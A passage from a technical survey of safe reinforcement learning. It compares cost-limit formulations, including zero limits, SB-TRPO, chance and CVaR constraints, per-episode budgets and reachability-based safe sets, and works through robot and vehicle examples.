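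A finite λ can still be optimal without the bound. In the earlier choice between a safe route and a risky one, the optimal λ was exactly 5 with a limit of 0.1. With a limit of 0, every λ of 5 or more is optimal, because any λ above 5 makes the safe route better. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a similar result for control systems that fail within a bounded time once failure is unavoidable. In these systems, above some finite penalty, every optimal policy is safe and earns the highest reward that a safe policy can.

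That finite penalty can still be enormous. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calculates how large λ must be for any reduction in cost to outweigh any gain in reward:

λ > R_max / ((1 − γ) · γᵀ · H · P).

R_max is the largest reward per step, T is the length of the episode, H is the smallest difference between two costs, and P is the smallest probability of reaching a state in the sampled data. With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100, H = 1 and P = 0.001, λ must exceed about 270,000. If P is one in a million, λ must exceed about 270 million.

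When a robot can take arbitrarily small risks, it may still take some risk at every finite λ. Suppose it can cut a corner by any amount x between 0 and 1, which gains x in reward and adds x² to the probability of a collision. The score, x − λx², is highest at x = 1/(2λ), which is above zero for every finite λ. At λ = 10, the robot cuts the corner by 0.05 and collides on one trip in 400. At λ = 100, it collides on one in 40,000.

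### A penalty that never falls and a signal that fades

With a limit of 0, λ can only rise, because the cost is never below the limit. *SB-TRPO* points out that the result then depends heavily on the initial value of λ. If it is too small, the robot stays unsafe for a long time, and if it is too large, the robot becomes overcautious and λ cannot fall to correct this.

In principle, a large λ does no harm, because a policy with zero cost has zero penalty whatever the value of λ. But a robot that is still learning nearly always has some cost. Suppose it averages 75 unsafe steps per episode for the first ten rounds. With a step size K of 0.01, this permanently adds 7.5 to λ, and cost then has about 88% of the weight in every later update.

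When the average cost is near zero, λ rises too slowly. An average cost of 0.02 raises it by only 0.0002 per round, so adding 1 to λ takes 5,000 rounds. Violations are also too rare to appear in most batches of training data. If one episode in 1,000 has a violation, 98% of 20-episode batches have a cost of exactly zero. The algorithm can't learn to avoid risk from those batches, so it improves only the reward.

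When a violation occurs, the algorithm still has to identify its cause. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026) describes this problem for recorded episodes that stop at the first unsafe step. The label records that a violation occurred, but the mistake that caused it may have come many steps earlier.

*AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023) tested whether changing the cost limit or the cost function could eliminate violations. In Safety Gym, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to a limit of 0.5, but neither eliminated violations when the limit was 0. The paper then tried limits below zero, which are impossible to meet. CPO came close to zero violations at −0.1 and reached zero at −1, but its reward dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian performed much the same with a negative limit as with a limit of 0.

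Another experiment replaced the cost of 1 per violation with a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint but again lost much of its reward. The Lagrangian agent came close to zero violations and still did its task well, which supports the view that sparse costs are part of the problem.

Because no hand-written cost worked well for both algorithms, He and colleagues searched for one automatically. They started with 50 small neural networks, each producing an extra cost to add to the original. They trained agents with every network, kept the best tenth of the networks, altered those at random and repeated. Agents trained with the resulting cost had zero violations in all the test environments once training converged, with rewards comparable to those of ordinary training. This is the best evidence that a zero limit can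 work with standard algorithms, although the search requires training many agents that violate the constraint.

### How CPO gets stuck

When no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step, which lowers the cost and ignores the reward. With a limit of zero, CPO may never stop taking these steps, as *SB-TRPO* shows with a small example.

The robot can enter a room for a reward of 1 or stay outside for no reward. Inside, it can act carefully or carelessly, and acting carelessly causes a violation. It enters with probability p and, once inside, is careless with probability q. Without discounting, its expected reward is p and its expected cost is p × q. The best policy always enters and is never careless.

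Suppose training starts with p = q = 0.5, so the cost is 0.25. To reach zero cost, CPO would have to set p or q to exactly 0. It cannot do so in one update, because its measure of the difference between two policies is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes took. Both probabilities therefore stay above 0 after every update, and CPO remains in recovery.

A recovery step never raises p, because as long as the robot is sometimes careless, entering more often increases the cost and uses up some of the change that the update allows. CPO therefore makes the robot both less careless and less likely to enter. If the updates are very small, q approaches 0 while p falls from 1/2 to about 1/3. The robot ends up nearly safe, but it earns only about a third of the reward that a perfectly safe policy could earn.

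### Requiring only part of the possible reduction

*SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong) proposes a less demanding update. Its algorithm, safety-biased trust region policy optimization (SB-TRPO), first finds the lowest cost that any policy close to the current one can achieve. The next policy must achieve at least a fraction β of the reduction from the current cost to that minimum, and among the policies that do, the algorithm picks the one with the highest reward. With β = 1, it behaves like CPO. The experiments use β = 0.75.

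Suppose one update can lower the cost at the doorway from 0.25 to 0.15 at best. SB-TRPO then has to lower it by 0.075, to 0.175. The table compares the two updates under the same limit on how much the policy can change.

| | Chance of entering, p | Chance of being careless, q | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| After a CPO recovery step | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
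| After an SB-TRPO update | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.175 |

SB-TRPO achieves the whole reduction by making the robot more careful inside the room, which lets it enter more often.

Wagner and colleagues prove that, in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, this idealized update makes the cost converge to the lowest level any policy can achieve, regardless of the starting policy. If β is below 1, the reward also converges to the highest level possible at that cost. The cost therefore approaches zero when zero-cost policies exist. When some risk is unavoidable, the algorithm still approaches the lowest achievable cost, whereas no policy could meet a plain limit of zero. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it doesn't show how safe the robot is after a given amount of training.

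No one can calculate the exact update for neural networks, so the practical version computes one step that would raise the reward and another that would lower the cost, then blends them. Suppose the reward step would raise the cost by 1 and the cost step would lower it by 3. With β = 0.75, the blend must lower the cost by 75% of 3, or 2.25, so the cost step needs a weight of about 0.81.

The guarantee for this version is much weaker and does not ensure that the cost reaches zero. If the gradients are exact and the step is small enough, the cost falls whenever its gradient is not zero. The reward does not fall as long as β is below 1, the reward gradient is not zero, and the cost step does not point away from that gradient.

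### Results with a limit of zero

The experiments compare SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, including the hardest versions of the navigation tasks. The other ten all had a cost limit of 0. Each algorithm trained for 20 million steps from each of five random starting points, and the results are averaged over the last 50 episodes. "Safe reward" counts the reward of any episode with a violation as 0. The table shows SB-TRPO, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian.

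| Task | SB-TRPO: episodes without violations | Safe reward | CPO: episodes without violations | Safe reward | TRPO-Lagrangian: episodes without violations | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 7.5 | 99% | 0.96 | 81% | 11 |
| Point Push | 79% | 0.33 | 77% | −1.2 | 78% | −0.49 |
| Car Push | 71% | 0.38 | 93% | −1.3 | 89% | −0.19 |
| Point Goal | 68% | 1.6 | 86% | −1.3 | 79% | 0.09 |
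| Car Goal | 66% | 1.4 | 82% | −0.73 | 75% | 0.23 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100% | 860 | 100% | 880 | 60% | 72 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98% | 48 | 99% | −3.8 | 33% | 1.3 |

On Car Circle, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned almost eight times as much safe reward. CPO's updates there mostly pointed at right angles to the direction of higher reward or away from it, as one would expect from an algorithm that spends most of its time in recovery. On the two Goal tasks, CPO was clearly safer but earned a negative reward. These tasks penalize moving away from the goal, so a robot that never moved would have earned more. On Hopper Velocity, however, CPO did as well as SB-TRPO, so a zero limit does not always leave it stuck in recovery.

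SB-TRPO was far from safe on the navigation tasks. On Point Goal, about one episode in three contained a violation and the mean cost was 18, so the episodes with violations averaged about 56 unsafe steps. This agent would still meet the usual cost limit of 25.

Even a 100% safety rate over fifty episodes shows only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 6% of a policy's episodes contain a violation. SB-TRPO's mean cost on Hopper Velocity was also slightly above zero, at 0.00028.

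The comparison probably favors SB-TRPO somewhat. Wagner and colleagues tried several values of β before settling on 0.75, but ran the other algorithms with a public software library's default settings, changing only the cost limit. This may have most disadvantaged the Lagrangian methods with a listed starting λ of 0.001, since Wagner and colleagues argue that the starting value matters a great deal when the limit is zero.

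In theory, every β below 1 leads to the same final cost and reward. In the experiments, raising β from 0.6 to 0.9 made the agents steadily safer but reduced their reward. The results may differ from the theory partly because training stopped too early. On a button-pressing task, both safety and reward kept improving in a run more than twice as long.

### Raising the limit to 15

Wagner and colleagues also trained four of the other algorithms with a cost limit of 15. CPO performed very differently with this small allowance than with a limit of zero.

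| Task | Episodes without violations, limit 0 | Limit 15 | Safe reward, limit 0 | Limit 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99% | 54% | 0.96 | 8.3 |
| Point Push | 77% | 61% | −1.2 | 0.24 |
| Point Goal | 86% | 69% | −1.3 | 0.29 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 99% | 0.1% | −3.8 | 0.001 |

On Swimmer Velocity, nearly every episode now broke the speed limit. The other three algorithms also broke it in at least 99% of episodes. An agent allowed 15 steps above the speed limit has an incentive to use them, even though the results at a cost limit of zero show that it could have avoided nearly all of them.

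*SB-TRPO* concludes that on the easier tasks the higher limit made agents much less safe without substantially improving their rewards. This is too strong for Car Circle, where CPO's safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, even though almost half of its episodes counted as 0. The safe reward of C-TRPO, a related algorithm, rose from 0.54 to 11. A limit above zero seems to have let both leave recovery and learn the task. That might be a good trade when some amount of the harm is acceptable.

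The paper has better evidence for its objection that a positive limit is really an algorithm setting. The level of violations an algorithm needs to make progress depends on the task, the algorithm and the neural network. It is around 17 on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push and well below 1 on the circle and speed tasks.

Wagner and colleagues attribute the remaining violations partly to sparse costs and to noise in gradients estimated from limited data, which affect all the algorithms they tested. They therefore recommend adding safeguards when the agent is deployed. On Point Goal, these safeguards would have to prevent violations in about a third of all episodes.

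## Limiting the probability of violation, the worst episodes or every episode's total

A designer who finds a limit on the average cost too weak and a limit of zero too hard to train for can use one of three constraints in between. A chance constraint limits the share of episodes that contain any violation. A conditional value at risk (CVaR) constraint limits the average cost of the worst episodes. An almost-sure constraint limits the total cost of every episode. All three can still allow collisions, and the almost-sure constraint can allow more of them than an ordinary CMDP does.

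### The probability of any violation

A chance constraint requires that

P(the episode contains at least one violation) ≤ δ.

With δ = 0.1, at most one trip in ten may include a collision. This is closely related to a limit on the expected number of violations. Let N be the number of unsafe steps in an episode, and let V be 1 if N is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. V is never larger than N, so the average of V is never larger than the average of N. The average of V is the probability of a violation, which gives

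P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

This is why an undiscounted limit of δ on the expected number of unsafe steps also guarantees the chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues call the chance constraint "quite challenging" to solve directly. Most researchers approximate it, for example with this bound, or add assumptions such as known linear dynamics.

The two sides are equal when no episode can contain more than one violation. If a collision costs 1 and ends the trip, as in the earlier examples, an undiscounted CMDP with d = 0.1 is a chance constraint with δ = 0.1.

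When episodes continue after a violation, E[N] equals the probability of a violation multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in episodes that have at least one. That average was about 56 for the SB-TRPO agent on the Point Goal task. If it stayed the same, reducing E[N] to 0.1 would leave a violation in only one episode in 560, whereas a chance constraint with δ = 0.1 would allow one in ten.

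The designer can avoid this excess caution by adding one bit to the state, which records whether the episode has already had a violation, and assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation only. The expected undiscounted cost then equals the probability of a violation, and methods for ordinary CMDPs apply. This version also shows a weakness of chance constraints, which is that once the robot has bumped into one shelf, further collisions on that trip add no cost, so the constraint gives it no reason to be careful until the next trip. A limit on the expected number of collisions counts every collision equally.

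How strict a chance constraint is also depends on what counts as one episode. If the designer treats a shift of ten trips as one episode, δ = 0.1 allows a collision in 10% of shifts. If each trip is its own episode and the trips are independent, the same δ allows a collision in 65% of shifts.

### A humanoid and a drone

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues at Caltech, takes this approach to real robots. The algorithm starts from the change to the policy that PPO, a standard method without constraints, would make. Let ξ be the direction of that change and V the amount by which the safety cost exceeds its limit, which is negative for a safe policy. The algorithm makes the change if

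αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and otherwise replaces it with the closest change that satisfies this condition. α and β are positive constants. The middle term predicts how much the change will raise the safety cost, so a safe policy may use up only part of its slack in one update, and an unsafe policy has to become safer. The last term rules out large changes, for which the prediction is less reliable.

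Mestres and colleagues prove that if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability no later policy exceeds the limit by more than a certain margin. The margin depends on the errors in estimating V and its gradient, and part of it shrinks as the algorithm runs more episodes per update.

V can in principle come from the chance constraint itself, but each episode then shows only whether a violation occurred, that one result applies equally to hundreds of actions, and learning tended to stall. The robots therefore trained with a limit on the expected discounted number of unsafe steps, and got less credit for safe steps near the edge of the safe region. The intended limit on the probability of a violation was 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone.

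The humanoid, a Unitree G1, learned to walk, squat and crawl in simulation. While squatting, it had to keep the base of its body at least 0.4 meters above the ground, and while crawling, it had to keep its base and head below 0.2 meters. Ordinary PPO broke these limits, but the constrained agent learned the same motions while staying within them. When walking, the constrained agent had far fewer violations than PPO and eventually earned similar rewards.

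On the squatting task, the constrained agent was safer than CPO and received more reward. It was also safer than a PPO-Lagrangian agent that received nearly the same reward. PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty did about as well as the constrained agent, but the right penalty depended heavily on the task.

The drone, a small Crazyflie, had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds. Some obstacles moved at random and others flew toward the drone, which had to stay at least 0.1 meters away from them and from the edge of the arena. In simulation, its violation rate stayed low throughout training while its reward was comparable to PPO's. The policies then controlled the physical robots without further training, and the drone avoided its obstacles. These flights are demonstrations, and showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of flights contain a violation would take about 60 flights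 without one.

Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments did not meet their proof's conditions on the number of episodes per update and the step size. No one has a tight bound on the estimation errors. For crawling, the height limit also changed during training, from 0.3 to 0.2 meters.

Discounting widens the gap, because it lets the probability of a violation exceed δ. For episodes of n steps, the paper's bound on that probability is δκ, where

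κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾) / n.

The experiments used γ = 0.99 and ten-second episodes, which are 500 steps long for the humanoid and 1,000 for the drone. These settings make δκ about 3 for the humanoid and 115 for the drone. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at these settings, and the only evidence that the robots are safe comes from the experiments.

### The average of the worst episodes

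CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction q of episodes, such as the worst tenth. If C is an episode's total cost, the constraint is

min over ν of { ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / q } ≤ d.

The best ν is the cost that separates the worst fraction q of episodes from the rest, and the second term adds the average amount by which the worst episodes exceed ν. The earlier policy, with a cost of 100 in one episode in ten and 0 in the rest, meets a limit of 25 on the mean but fails the same limit on CVaR, which is 100 for q = 0.1.

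Now suppose 5% of trips end in a collision with a cost of 1. Half of the worst tenth of trips then end in a collision, so the average cost of that tenth is 0.5. In general, if the collision probability p is at most q, the CVaR over the worst fraction q of trips is p/q. A CVaR limit of 0.1 on the worst tenth therefore requires p to be at most 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

An ordinary undiscounted CMDP with d = 0.01 would impose the same requirement. For a harm that happens at most once per episode and always has the same cost, CVaR is just a stricter limit on the average. It does more than that only when some bad episodes are much worse than others.

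Even then, a CVaR limit allows extreme episodes if they are rare enough. With a limit of 25 on the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes, a robot could spend one in every 400 of its 1,000-step episodes entirely in contact with an obstacle, compared with one in 40 under the same limit on the mean of all episodes. CVaR also pools episodes from all starting states. A CVaR limit of 0.1 rules out the earlier policy that collides on every trip from the loading dock, where 5% of trips start, but it would allow that policy if only 1% of trips started there.

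An algorithm can enforce the limit by adjusting ν along with the policy and a Lagrange multiplier. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) describes an early method of this kind, which also adds a variable to the state for the CVaR calculation, and cites later versions for PPO and SAC. The estimates are noisy because only episodes that cost more than ν affect the penalty, and the worst tenth of a batch of 30 is only three episodes.

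Tests of risk-averse methods have had mixed results. Sootla and colleagues found that an agent with a CVaR limit failed on a simulated robot arm. It came fairly close to their own method on two Safety Gym tasks, but they conclude that CVaR can leave a significant number of episodes over the limit. It is unclear how strict the tested limit was. They set the CVaR level to 0.01 and describe this as an approximation of an almost-sure limit, which suggests the worst 1% of episodes, but under the formula printed in the paper, 0.01 means the worst 99%, which is nearly the plain average. In Tetteh and Fleming's 2026 experiments, penalizing the upper end of the predicted costs worked on most running tasks but failed among dense hazards.

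### A budget for every episode

An almost-sure limit on the total requires that

P(c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T ≤ d) = 1.

Unlike a limit on CVaR, a limit on every episode's total makes no exception for rare episodes or rare starting states. Sootla and colleagues give the example of landing a plane, where a 0.99 probability of meeting the safety constraint may not be enough.

To use such an allowance well, an agent has to know how much of it is left. Sauté RL therefore adds the remaining budget z to the state. It starts at d, and each step changes it to

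z′ = (z − c) / γ,

or simply z − c without discounting. As long as z is not negative, the agent receives its usual reward. Once z is negative, it receives a large penalty at every step instead. Here is a short episode with a budget of 2, no discounting, a reward of 1 per step and a penalty of 200:

| Step | Budget before the step | Cost | Budget after the step | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
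| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −200 |

The robot exceeds its cost budget at step 4. Without discounting, nothing can restore the budget, so the penalty continues until the episode ends. A well-trained agent would observe at step 3 that it had no budget left and would avoid any further cost.

This turns the task into an ordinary MDP with no constraint and no Lagrange multiplier, so standard algorithms can solve it. With an infinite penalty, any policy whose expected score is finite has zero probability of exceeding the limit. Real training needs a finite penalty, and the agent may then accept a small risk of exceeding the limit if the reward is high enough, as it would with any fixed penalty for collisions. In one test, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over the limit, but the number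 was higher again at 10,000 and 100,000, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

On a pendulum swing-up task, the Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within a budget of 30 in every test episode, while the Lagrangian agents and CPO sometimes exceeded it. Each test used 100 episodes, which is far too few to establish that an agent stays within the budget with probability one.

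In a double-pendulum task, agents with an average limit learned to act safely from some starting positions and unsafely from others, like the robot at the loading dock. Sauté RL performed best overall, but its agent needed to observe the remaining budget. When the researchers hid that information, the agent left part of the budget unused and did the task much worse.

In Safety Gym, a few episodes still exceeded the budget of 20. In most episodes the agent earned as much reward as a Lagrangian agent, but in some it apparently gave up the task to stay safe, which lowered its average reward.

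Because the budget is part of the state, one policy can also work for several budgets. An agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 stayed within budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than one trained only with a budget of 60.

Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues) addresses this problem by varying the budget as the agent learns.

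Discounting can allow extra violations here too. With γ = 0.99, if a robot starts with a budget of 1 and has no collisions for 70 steps, its budget grows to about 2, so it could then collide twice. Sootla and colleagues avoided this by using γ = 1 for the budget in all their experiments.

### One collision on every trip

If a collision costs 1 and there is no discounting, a guarantee that no trip's total cost will exceed 1 still allows one collision on every trip. The earlier fleet of a thousand warehouse robots could then have 7.3 million collisions a year, ten times as many as under an average limit of 0.1. The designer cannot tighten the guarantee gradually, because any limit below 1 forbids all collisions and so is as hard to meet as a limit of zero.

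Castellano and colleagues study guaranteed limits on damage that comes in whole units. In their simplest example, the agent can repeat an action that earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or it can end the episode. If no episode may exceed five units of damage, the best policy takes the action five times and then stops. A policy that ignores past damage could only meet this limit by never taking the action.

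With a limit of 5 on the average, the best policy instead repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. One episode in six has no damage, and about one in 38 has 20 units or more. Limiting every episode's total removes the extreme episodes, which is valuable if a sixth unit would destroy the machine. It is worth much less if each unit is an injury to a different person, because the average damage is 5 under both limits.

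Castellano and colleagues also calculate the *minimal budget* k(s, a), the smallest number of units that is certain to be enough after taking action a in state s:

k(s, a) = max over possible next states s′ of [D + min over a′ of k(s′, a′)].

D is 1 if the move to s′ can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent may take an action only if its remaining budget is at least k. Suppose the robot must cross an icy ramp three times to finish its trip, and each crossing can cause one unit of damage. The minimal budget is 3, whether the chance of slipping is one in two or one in a million.

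Because only the possibility of damage matters, the agent doesn't need accurate probabilities, and Castellano and colleagues describe the minimal budget as cheap to learn. But the agent does have to observe every possible transition at least once. If the rarest has probability μ, their bound requires

(1/μ) · ln(2S²A/η)

tries of each action in each state, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and η is the accepted probability of missing a transition. With 100 states, four actions, η = 0.05 and μ = 0.001, that is about 14,300 tries per action and state. If μ is one in a million, it is about 14.3 million. The analysis also assumes a simulator in which the agent can try any action from any state, since nobody would collect this data by crashing real robots.

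### Limits that hold at every moment

*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) requires the running total of costs to stay within a budget B at every moment of the episode, with probability one. If costs are never negative, the running total never falls, so this is the same as a limit on the final total. The two differ when the agent can replenish what it uses. Refueling a car, for example, is a negative cost, so a route could satisfy a limit on the final total even if the car would run out of fuel before reaching the filling station.

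Finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-hard, because the knapsack problem, choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag, is a special case. At each step, the agent takes or leaves one item, with its value as the reward and its weight as the cost. The budget is the bag's capacity, so a policy that never exceeds it corresponds to a set of items that fits in the bag.

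A limit on the average avoids this difficulty because the agent can randomize. Suppose the bag can hold 10 kg, and each of two items weighs 6 kg and is worth 6. With an average limit, the agent always takes the first item and takes the second with probability 2/3. The average weight is 10 kg and the average value is 10, but the bag is too heavy whenever it contains both items. Under an anytime constraint, the agent can take only one item, for a value of 6.

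If each item weighed 5 kg, both would fit and the value would be 12, but at 5.01 kg each, the value would fall back to 6. A slight error in measuring a cost can therefore greatly change the best achievable reward. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard.

This matters less when the cost counts collisions. The agent only has to remember its total so far. With whole-number costs and a budget of 5, there are six permitted totals, so the enlarged problem is manageable. For costs with many digits, McMahan and Zhu round the totals. As long as individual costs are not too large, this gives an efficient algorithm that earns at least the best reward possible within the budget but may exceed the budget by a small chosen margin. Exceeding it slightly is reasonable for fuel if the tank has a reserve.

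Anytime constraints also have an advantage over average limits when an operator has to explain an accident. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic once it takes the running total into account, so the operator never has to justify an action chosen at random.

### Remaining budgets and average limits

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) applies the idea of a remaining budget to the ordinary limit on expected cost. Using recorded data, the method estimates the lowest expected future cost that any policy could achieve after each action. The agent then chooses the most rewarding action whose estimated cost is within its remaining budget. The estimate does not depend on the policy the agent is learning, so there is no Lagrange multiplier to tune.

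In a deterministic task, the agent can subtract each cost from its budget as it goes. Brahmanage and Kumar point out that this doesn't work when outcomes are random. Suppose the parcel robot has a budget of 0.1 and takes a shortcut with a 10% chance of a collision. If it gets through, it has incurred no cost, so its budget is still 0.1 and it can take another such shortcut. Over ten shortcuts, the chance of at least one collision is 65%. In random environments, the method therefore tracks a different quantity, designed to keep the expected cost within the limit.

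The method matched or outperformed earlier methods on standard benchmarks and on a ship navigation task. The ship data came from the Singapore Strait, where learning by trial and error would be too dangerous. The limit still applies to the average, so an individual voyage can exceed it.

### Which constraint implies which

Wachi and colleagues' survey compares seven formulations. Four limit an average or a probability: the expected total cost, the expected time in unsafe states, the probability of entering an unsafe state, and the expected cost of each step. The other three set limits that must hold with probability one, on either an episode's total cost or the cost of each step, with a threshold that is fixed or changes over time.

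A limit on the expected time in unsafe states is a special case of a limit on expected total cost. Without discounting, it also limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state to the same number. An almost-sure limit d on total cost is equivalent to a limit on each step, because the total stays within d exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the per-step form is easier to handle, but note that it does not cover CVaR or the usual limit on expected cost.

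The survey makes a similar translation for the expected total. But the threshold for each step then depends on the average total the policy has accumulated so far, so the designer cannot fix it in advance.

CVaR is not among the seven, but its place follows from its definition. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average over all episodes and at most the cost of the single worst one. A guaranteed total of at most d therefore implies a CVaR of at most d, which implies a mean of at most d. If CVaR is taken over the worst fraction q of episodes, limiting it to d also ensures that at most a fraction q of episodes exceed d. Conversely, if costs are never negative, a mean of at most q × d keeps CVaR within d.

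Chance constraints do not fit into this order. A chance constraint limits the share of trips with a collision, but not how bad a trip can get. Capping every trip's total at 1 or more limits how bad a trip can get, but still allows a collision on every trip. A designer who wants to limit both the share of trips with a collision and the harm in any one trip needs both constraints.

The table compares the constraints for undiscounted costs of 1 per violation. The second column is for trips that end when there is a collision, and the third is for episodes that always last 1,000 steps.

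| Constraint | Largest share of trips that can end in a collision | Largest share of episodes that can be unsafe at every step | What else it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total at most d | 10% with d = 0.1 | 1 in 40 with d = 25 | The probability of any violation is at most d |
| Probability of any violation at most δ | 10% with δ = 0.1 | 1 in 10 with δ = 0.1 | The expected total is at most δ times the number of steps |
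| CVaR of the worst tenth at most d | 1% with d = 0.1 | 1 in 400 with d = 25 | The expected total is at most d, and at most a tenth of episodes cost more than d |
| Every episode's total at most d | 100% with d = 1 | None with d = 25, but every episode can have 25 unsafe steps | The expected total and CVaR are at most d |
| Any of these with a limit of 0 | None | None | No violations, with probability one |

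## Requiring safety at every step

A state-wise constraint applies to each step of each episode separately. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, a policy is feasible only if every step it can produce has a cost of at most w. If a collision has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and w is 0, the constraint permits the same policies as a CMDP with a cost limit of zero, but a designer can enforce it differently. Testing a limit on an expected sum takes many episodes, whereas a controller can test a limit on one step before it acts, although it then has to look further ahead than that step.

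### A car that is already too close

The car in the earlier braking example can brake at up to 5 m/s², so it needs 10 meters to stop from 10 m/s. Suppose it is traveling at that speed 8 meters from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, so it has passed every check on its cost so far. But even with full braking, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

*Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) defines the *safe set*, or viability kernel, as the states from which a controller can avoid failure forever. For the car, at distance x from the wall and with speed v, the safe set contains every state with x ≥ v²/10.

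From any state in the safe set, at least one action leads to another state in the set, because otherwise the car could not stay safe forever. A controller that starts in the set and always picks such an action never crashes, so at each step it only has to check whether the next state is in the set. At 10 meters and 10 m/s, only full braking passes this check.

### Finding the safe set

For a small problem, a computer can find the safe set by elimination. It divides the possible positions and speeds into a grid and starts with every state in which nothing has gone wrong yet. It then deletes each state from which every action leads outside the remaining set. The first pass removes states one step away from an unavoidable collision, and the second removes those two steps away. The computer stops when a pass removes nothing. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*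 (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure for an object with only a position and a speed, and even that requires a grid of 60,379 states.

A grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 states for two variables and 10 billion for five. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit of grid methods at about five continuous variables, but a common model of a quadrotor drone has nine.

### The worst margin in place of a sum

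Learning methods avoid the grid by estimating a value for each state, much as they do for reward. Let g(s) be the *safety margin* in state s. For the car, this is its distance from the wall, which becomes negative if the car goes through. The *reachability value* is

V(s) = max over policies of [min over t of g(sₜ)].

A CMDP adds up costs over time, whereas this value depends only on the worst moment, so a long safe stretch cannot make up for a crash. The braking car's worst moment is when it stops, which gives V = x − v²/10. The value is 2 from 12 meters and −2 from 8 meters. The safe set is every state where V is at least 0.

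The worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst one after the best next action:

V(s) = min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}.

This equation also has false solutions. If no margin is ever below −100, then V = −100 in every state satisfies it, even though that would mean no state is safe. An algorithm that applies the equation repeatedly may therefore settle on a wrong answer. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solve this problem with a discount factor:

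V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), maxₐ V(s′)}.

Here too, γ can stand for the probability that the episode continues, and the first term covers the case in which it ends now. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single solution. That solution approaches the true value as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the car is 8 meters from the wall at 10 m/s, makes one decision per second and brakes fully. After one second it is 0.5 meters from the wall at 5 m/s, and after two seconds it has stopped at −2 meters. With γ = 0.9, one can work backward:

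- Once the car has stopped at −2 meters, its margin gets no worse, so V = −2.
- One second earlier, V = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × min{0.5, −2} = −1.75.
- At the start, V = 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × min{8, −1.75} = −0.775.

The starting value is negative, so the method correctly classifies the state as unsafe.

Fisac and colleagues checked values learned in this way against exact solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. More recently, *λ-Reachability* (2026) applies the same equation to humanoid robots, and *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) applies it to cars.

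### When discounting hides a crash

With γ = 0.8, the same calculation gives −2, then −1.5, then +0.4. The car is certain to crash, but its value is positive because the present margin of 8 meters now has a weight of 20%. The starting value also depends on the time between decisions. At ten decisions a second, it is +2.8 with γ = 0.9 and −1.3 with γ = 0.99. Rao and colleagues raise the safety discount factor from 0.85 to 0.99 as training progresses, which makes learning easier at first and more accurate later.

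Hsu and colleagues avoid such false positives by also requiring the car to reach a target, such as a standstill, before it hits anything. If an episode ends before the car reaches the target, this counts against the car. Discounting can then make the computed set too small, but not too large.

Another solution is to discount the margin itself, so that the value is the smallest γᵗg(sₜ) along the path. Because γ is positive, discounting never changes a margin's sign. With γ = 0.8, the discounted margins are 8, 0.4 and −1.28, so the value is −1.28, and it would be negative for any other γ. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proves that the learning equation for this kind of value has exactly one solution, with the correct boundary.

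This may still be hard to use with a neural network. In an endless task, the smallest discounted margin of every safe state is 0. With γ = 0.99, a state that leads to a crash 500 steps later, at a margin of −2, has a value of about −0.013, so a small error could make the network classify that state as safe.

### Filters, barrier functions and shields

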